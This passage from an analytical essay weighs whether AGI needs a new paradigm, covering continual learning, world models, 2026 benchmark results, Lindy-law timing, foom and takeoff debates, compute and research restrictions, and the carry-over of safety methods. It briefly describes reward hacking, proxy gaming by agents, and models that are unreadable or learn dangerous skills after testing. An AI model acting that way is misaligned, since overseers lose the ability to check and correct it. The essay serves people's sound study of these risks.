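The two past cases fit the distinction between a shift and an evolution badly, so it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Researchers were already working on every part of AlphaGo, so it would probably have looked like an evolution in 2015. The transformer was a new architecture, but other groups were already trying to get rid of recurrence. Hassabis's "Transformer level" breakthrough could therefore turn out to be an evolution. The report itself describes world models as a possible shift if developers build them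 in explicitly, but as an evolution if they are integrated into existing models or emerge from training.

### Continual learning

More people name continual learning than any other candidate. A deployed language model keeps nothing from its context window, the text it can attend to at once, so an assistant that learns on Monday how a company files its invoices has to be told again on Tuesday or look up its own notes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had solved the problem yet, and told Y Combinator that the current workaround of putting everything into the context window was like duct tape.

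Catastrophic forgetting prevents the obvious remedy, continued training, from working. For example, a network might have a single weight w, an old task with loss (w − 3)² and a new task with loss (w − 7)². Training on the new task alone moves w to 7, where the loss on the old task is 16. Training on both at once moves w to 5, where each loss is 4. Both losses can reach zero only if the new task can use a second weight without disturbing the first. A large language model has spare weights, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't stop new material from changing the weights that hold old knowledge.

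Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta published one of the clearest results using this idea in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model stores part of its knowledge in a large table and uses only a few entries for any given text. To teach it new facts, they updated only the entries that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they fine-tuned the whole network on the same facts and 71% with a popular method that uses fewer computing resources. This is a big improvement, but the test covered only isolated facts, and losing 11% with every batch would soon add up. Learning a skill over months is harder to test, and nobody has published a convincing demonstration at the scale of the leading models.

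Hassabis thinks the best earlier work on continual learning is AlphaZero and its relatives, which kept building on what they already knew. But AlphaGo Zero learned only one game with fixed rules, so it didn't face the main difficulty, which is preserving an unrelated skill, such as chess, while learning something new.

Amodei doubts that continual learning is a barrier, because a model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Hassabis thinks a million tokens isn't much, because it holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Both are right about their own examples. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, so a programmer's assistant could keep a whole project in context. But an assistant that watched someone's life for 16 hours a day would collect about 1.4 billion tokens in a month, and full attention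 over them would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ scores per head. How far context can replace learning depends on which jobs general AI has to do.

### Memory

Longer context windows would not solve this by themselves. A system also has to find the information relevant to each decision, and Hassabis says this takes considerable resources even if everything fits in the context window. He would rather have a system store only what is important, as the brain does.

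*Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, is an attempt at continual learning. The model combines ordinary attention over recent text with a small network that serves as long-term memory, whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, the program measures how badly this network predicted the new content. Surprising content, which produces a larger error, changes the memory more, while a decay factor slowly clears out old material. Titans could still find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens, where several older designs failed. But the models were small, and the memory resets with each new text, so it extends the context without providing the lasting knowledge that continual learning requires.

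Titans is an elaborate relative of the LSTM, whose gates also controlled what it kept. If a design like this worked at full scale, it would be a new architecture that restored part of what the transformer dropped.

### World models

People choose actions partly by imagining the results. Hassabis thinks general AI needs a model of the physical world to plan this way over long periods, and gives the example of someone who studies for four years to get a better job in ten. He sees video generators as a step towards such a model, because a system that can produce a convincing video of pouring water has learned something about how liquids behave.

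LeCun objects to generating the film. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns its input into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the hidden or future part, ignoring details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. MuZero's hidden states worked on a similar principle. The network could get a perfect score by turning every scene into the same list. To prevent this, training takes the target from a slowly changing copy of the network, similar to how DQN computed its targets with a separate copy.

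Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned in this way from over a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To move an object, it receives a picture of the goal, predicts the outcome of many possible movements and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, and the tasks were short. LeCun hopes the same approach will extend to abstract plans such as entering a new market, but there is no comparable result for such plans.

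Dreamer 4 (2025), a generative model from Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind, learned to predict the screen in Minecraft from recordings of people playing. It then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside its own predictions. In the real game, which it had never played, it found diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions. Dreamer 4 learned its simulator from recordings, and if that also works for factories or laboratories, AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning could be used there without an existing simulator. The lack of one is part of what kept the method inside games, though it would still need a reliable score.

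### Training on experience

Silver and Sutton's proposal targets that second condition. They want agents that act over months or years instead of answering one question at a time, and that earn rewards from measurable consequences. An agent told to improve someone's fitness might be rewarded according to heart rate, sleep and steps walked. They cite AlphaProof as evidence that experience can supply more data than people do. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

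AlphaProof, however, could use Lean to check each proof within seconds. A fitness agent gets new sleep data only once a night, and the data may improve because the user went on holiday. Sleep and step counts are also only proxies for health, so a system optimized hard enough for them would start to raise them without improving health, as language models learn to score well on reward models without giving better answers.

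A modest version already works in a product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it retrains the model behind its code suggestions several times a day on how users respond to them. In its example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor had over 400 million requests a day to learn from and saw users' responses within seconds, a combination that few activities outside software offer.

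AI's inefficiency at learning from experience may be as large a problem as the limited supply of experience. The article in Transformer compares its author, who learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million road miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or over 130,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a teenager starts with 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and Waymo has to meet a higher safety standard. But pretraining was supposed to supply that kind of background, and language models still can't drive even after reading driving manuals.

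### The sceptics and the results of 2026

Chollet's own benchmark gives the sceptics their most direct test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out from experience what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions this takes compared with people, who can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has verified these scores:

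| Month (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third row is the one to compare with earlier models. The scores in March strongly supported the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience, but six months later that claim no longer held without qualification.

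Between the last two rows, the same model gained 37 points when the software around it used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in its context. This suggests that engineering can solve at least some of what people call the memory problem, without a new architecture. But OpenAI designed those features, and nobody has shown that they help as much on tasks very different from these games.

AI progress in mathematics was just as fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025 and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the two scores aren't for exactly the same problems, but no correction could explain so large a change.

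Outsiders don't know what methods OpenAI used to build Astra, so this doesn't establish that present methods were enough. Astra may be a transformer with far more reinforcement learning, or it may contain something that would count as a breakthrough if it were published. Now that laboratories publish less, an advance like the transformer might show up only as an unexplained jump in scores.

The sceptics were also less wrong than they can seem. LeCun's sentence was about "just" scaling language models, and no leading model since o1 has relied on scaled-up pretraining alone. Marcus writes that scaling was never going to lead to AGI "and it hasn't". That is true so far, but it would have been true of any method the year before it succeeded.

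Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests continual learning. A model that forgot everything after each game could still score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and FrontierMath's problems don't build on one another. FrontierMath answers can also be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning has the best rewards for that kind of work. A high score on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a good business plan or judge a colleague's excuse, both well within a typical person's abilities.

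Neither test requires a system to choose the question. Hassabis told Y Combinator in April that current systems clearly couldn't pass his old test of inventing a game as good as Go, though he said the problem might be how people use them. In January he had dismissed the Erdős problems as far from true invention. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 went well beyond those problems, but they settled conjectures that people had posed.

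Genewein and colleagues imagine training a system on everything people knew about physics before Newton and asking it to come up with general relativity, a thought experiment that Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* highlights. They think the system would be very unlikely to succeed, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. No person could have done it from that starting point either. Einstein had all three, along with the work of thousands of others between Newton's time and his own. Failing this test would show that a system is not a superintelligence, but would not show whether it matches a typical human.

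## What the past breakthroughs suggest about when the next would come and how fast it would act

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if AGI needs another breakthrough, the wait may be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of the same size, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that people who think language models are a dead end still have no reason to put AGI in the distant future.

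### The Lindy calculation

Suppose the present is equally likely to be any moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If T years have passed, the remaining wait is longer than t years when that share is below T/(T + t), so:

P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

With T = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which gives Alexander's 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%, and the chance of waiting more than 81 years is 9/90, or 10%.

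The result depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Apart from AlphaGo, the dates below come from Alexander's own list of landmarks.

| Last breakthrough | T in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
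| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 10 years | 3.3 years | 10 years | 33% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Alexander has a reason to choose the transformer, since critics like LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. But someone who counts o1 as a breakthrough gets twice the probability from the same formula.

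The formula also fails just after a breakthrough. One day after, T is one day, so the formula gives a 50% chance of another breakthrough within the next day. If breakthroughs instead arrive at random at a steady average rate, the time already waited makes no difference. Two breakthroughs in 16 years, deep learning and the transformer, would give a 31% chance of another within three years and a median wait of five and a half years. One in 16 years would give a 17% chance and a median wait of 11 years. With so few events, nobody can tell which rate or formula is right.

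Alexander treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait. Easy discoveries run out, but he thinks growing numbers of researchers usually make up for this, and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search. But he argues too that the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling still works. If so, most of the new researchers are improving transformers, and their numbers are little help in predicting when someone will replace transformers. Alexander responds that alternatives are already available. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try them out, before progress continues.

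Hindsight is a more serious problem. In 2018 few people would have counted the transformer as the start of a breakthrough, because it looked like a modest improvement in translation. The next decisive paper may already exist, in which case the remaining delay is the time needed to develop it. Alexander's list also contains only ideas that worked. A new method could be as important as the transformer without being the one AGI needs. His 25% is the chance of any breakthrough of that size, so the chance of one that leads to AGI is lower.

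Another way to estimate the date is from compute. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects AGI to come from a new paradigm modelled on the brain, probably in 5 to 25 years. In reply, one reader saw no reason to expect it within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. A second reader answered that experiments on the right scale have only just become cheap. A human brain may perform roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, about as many as GPT-3's training took. That much computation now costs around $200,000. This second reader expected it to cost $30,000 in five years, but thought this argument alone supported at most about a 25% chance of AGI from such a paradigm within ten years.

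### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for one system quickly getting far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected many companies to make gradual progress by combining specialised tools and accumulated knowledge.

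AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument in October 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had built it with a simple design, without buying specialised parts from other companies. Within two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but argued that Go programs should not have improved this way if progress has to be slow and specific to each field.

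Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and finding another tool is little evidence of whether that will change. He thought the complexity of the human brain was better evidence.

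AlphaGo Zero learned faster than people in calendar time, but it needed millions of games, far more than any person could play. This weakens Yudkowsky's strongest comparison, which sets three days of training against centuries of human play. DeepMind's lead was also short, since Tencent's program was beating strong professionals the same year.

Language models later gave each side some support. One simple design now handles many kinds of tasks, which was unlikely on Hanson's view. But the models learned these tasks from human writing, the accumulated knowledge that Yudkowsky had dismissed, and rival developers have caught up quickly. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised earlier than he had argued in the debate with Hanson.

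### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued the opposing side in discussions that MIRI (2021) published. He expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before very powerful ones exist. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

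Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was overrating AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs. AlphaZero's results give a rough answer. It scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In Go, AlphaGo on eight GPUs led the best earlier program by 961 Elo points. Frequent draws in top-level chess make the chess gap look smaller, but the contrast fits Christiano's view. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, while Go had attracted only small teams, so a new method had more room to improve on existing Go programs. General AI now attracts far more money and people than computer chess ever did, so there is reason to expect a smaller jump from the next breakthrough.

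Yudkowsky countered with EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero. As he understood the result, it learned Atari games from 100,000 frames each, while the version of MuZero designed to use less data had needed 200 million. A single project can therefore greatly reduce the data a method needs, even in a field with well-funded laboratories. But this improvement was on one benchmark and led to no comparable improvement in what AI could do elsewhere.

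### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect a sudden jump but put too much weight on AI improving itself. He believes intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, yet the same design has produced farming, science and computers. Once researchers find this core, he expects one consumer graphics card to be enough to train an AI to human level.

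Byrnes estimates that after such a system first looks relevant to AGI, making it superintelligent would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. Superintelligent here means much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that starts from language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

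Byrnes bases this difference on how the two kinds of system learn. A language model gets human-level knowledge quickly by imitating text, but then has difficulty going beyond that text. A brain-like system would resemble AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch. Byrnes argues that a system able to reach human-level understanding by itself could go beyond it with little extra work.

AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans without slowing down at their level. But it had a perfect simulator and an exact score for every game, and a system that learns from the real world has neither. Byrnes says that a gradual takeoff requires some bottleneck that allows impressive results but holds the system below superintelligence, and that he can't think of one. Slow and unreliable feedback could be that bottleneck. He would probably answer that people learn a great deal from little experience, but nobody has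 yet built an algorithm that does.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum denies that a simple core would lead quickly to working algorithms. The transformer's history supports this objection, since its central formula fits on one line, but developers worked on scaling, data and training methods for more than seven years before DeepSeek-R1. Another reader noted that several designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone else answered that these designs share an overall approach and so may share its limits.

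To explain why nobody has found such a valuable idea already, Byrnes compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a proof can take a great deal of work to find and still look simple in hindsight. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. But Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI has since used one to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. If language models can contribute this much to mathematics, they may also help find the next paradigm, which would then arrive in a world that already has very capable AI.

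### Whether existing computers would shorten the delay

ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the transformer. Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone found a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could train a very large model quickly.

The hardware now exists, but a lack of hardware explains only part of the earlier delay. In 2017 Google was already using large amounts of computation for Go, but nobody had good evidence that using as much for text would be worthwhile. Developers also needed time after GPT-3 to train models with human feedback.

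A new method would face the same lack of evidence. Small experiments might not reveal its value, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A company would have to move chips from a method that already earns it billions to one that has worked only in small tests. Those chips might not suit the new method either. Transformers rely on large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, and a method that needed a different kind of calculation would waste much of a cluster's capacity.

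Reasoning models are the best precedent for rapid spread. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within four months, helped by the pretrained model and chips it already had. But reinforcement learning added a stage to an existing training process, and for R1-Zero that stage took less than 4% of the GPU time. A replacement for the transformer would require developers to repeat the rest of the training too, and they would first have to work out the new architecture's scaling laws. Kaplan's team got the transformer's scaling laws wrong, and DeepMind corrected them two years later.

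Refinement also takes less time when the first version is good. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the transformer needed little redesign, since a modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with several older parts. If a successor started out equally sound and a company was willing to pay for its development, it could probably go from first paper to leading product in a year or two. A successor that still needed its own Chinchilla correction and human-feedback methods could take as long as the transformer did.

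### What limits on hardware would achieve

Governments have restricted exports of advanced chips to slow AI development in some countries. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* examines how much progress would continue under such limits. It divides new methods into compute-dependent ones, which bring large benefits only with a lot of compute, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, Sanderson's team estimated compute-equivalent gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had much smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary position encoding.

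The team then trained small GPT-2-style models with and without several of these methods. A gain below 1 means a model needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, in which heads share keys and values | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which tokens attend to only some others | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
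| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the team predicted. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. The table also appears to contain an error. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so by the paper's definition their gains there should be at least 1.

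The paper concludes that limits on hardware slow progress but don't stop it. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B using about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours, on less powerful chips. The two companies also used different data and methods, so this isn't a clean comparison. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests that the export controls have an effect.

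Gundlach and colleagues strengthen the case for hardware limits, at least while transformers remain dominant. They find that methods have improved far more slowly at small scale than earlier estimates implied, so a developer without large clusters lacks most of the gains from better methods as well as the extra compute.

Fixed compute thresholds become easier to avoid as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about two years, and a 10²⁵ threshold would no longer cover it. Gundlach's results suggest a slower rate for small developers, but the threshold would still become less effective.

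If Byrnes is right, hardware limits would achieve very little, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew what every large data centre was running.

### Restricting research

Some people therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. In November 2025 MIRI proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The argument is that a cap on compute alone weakens over time, because each improvement in methods lets developers do more with the compute allowed. MIRI acknowledges that new ways of developing AI could make its agreement less effective.

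The transformer shows the main difficulty with screening papers for danger. A regulator in 2017 would have had to recognise danger in a paper about translating English into German and French that made no claims about general AI. A rule broad enough to catch it would also have caught much harmless work. Sanderson's team mentions monitoring or guiding algorithmic research as an option, but notes that few governments do so and that a lack of expertise and worries about innovation are obstacles.

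Byrnes would like AGI to arrive later but considers such rules hopeless. He thinks the dangerous work is researchers experimenting with toy models and posting the results online. He adds that campaigns against language models can backfire, because people developing more powerful alternatives can present their work as safer. Some already describe it as more controllable or robust.

Secrecy is a milder restriction that companies can adopt themselves. Byrnes thinks a group that kept its method secret and had a large lead could use that lead for careful testing, but he expects this to gain months at most. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which supports his estimate.

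### Whether safety methods would carry over

Much current safety work relies on particular features of language models. For example, developers can read a model's chain of thought because the model learned to write in human languages during pretraining. A system that learned from scratch, as AlphaZero did, might reason in numbers that nobody could read. Even R1-Zero, which started from a language model, produced reasoning that was hard to follow.

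Developers would also learn less from testing a system before release if it keeps learning afterward. Byrnes points out that it might fail a test of some dangerous skill and learn that skill later. He is equally doubtful about using the new systems to help with alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be easier than solving alignment. He therefore studies the brain now, hoping to learn how a brain-like AI would behave before anyone builds one.

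The past cases are somewhat more encouraging. Christiano's team developed learning from human preferences with simulated robots and games, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 five years later. The method carried over because it needs only examples of a system's behaviour and people to compare them. Its main weakness, reward hacking, carried over too. Similarly, the researchers who trained adversaries against KataGo's convolutional network used the same approach on a vision transformer and found the same kind of flaw.

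Methods that treat a system as a black box, isolated test environments and limits on what a system can access therefore have the best chance of remaining useful after a change of design. Black-box methods still assume that people can judge the behaviour they see, which becomes harder as systems surpass human abilities. How much other work remains useful depends on how much of today's design the successor keeps. If developers add lasting memory or a world model to a language model, much of today's work should still apply, although testing would have to continue after release. If the successor had never learned from human text, researchers would have to rebuild much of that work, and in Byrnes's scenario they would have two years at most.
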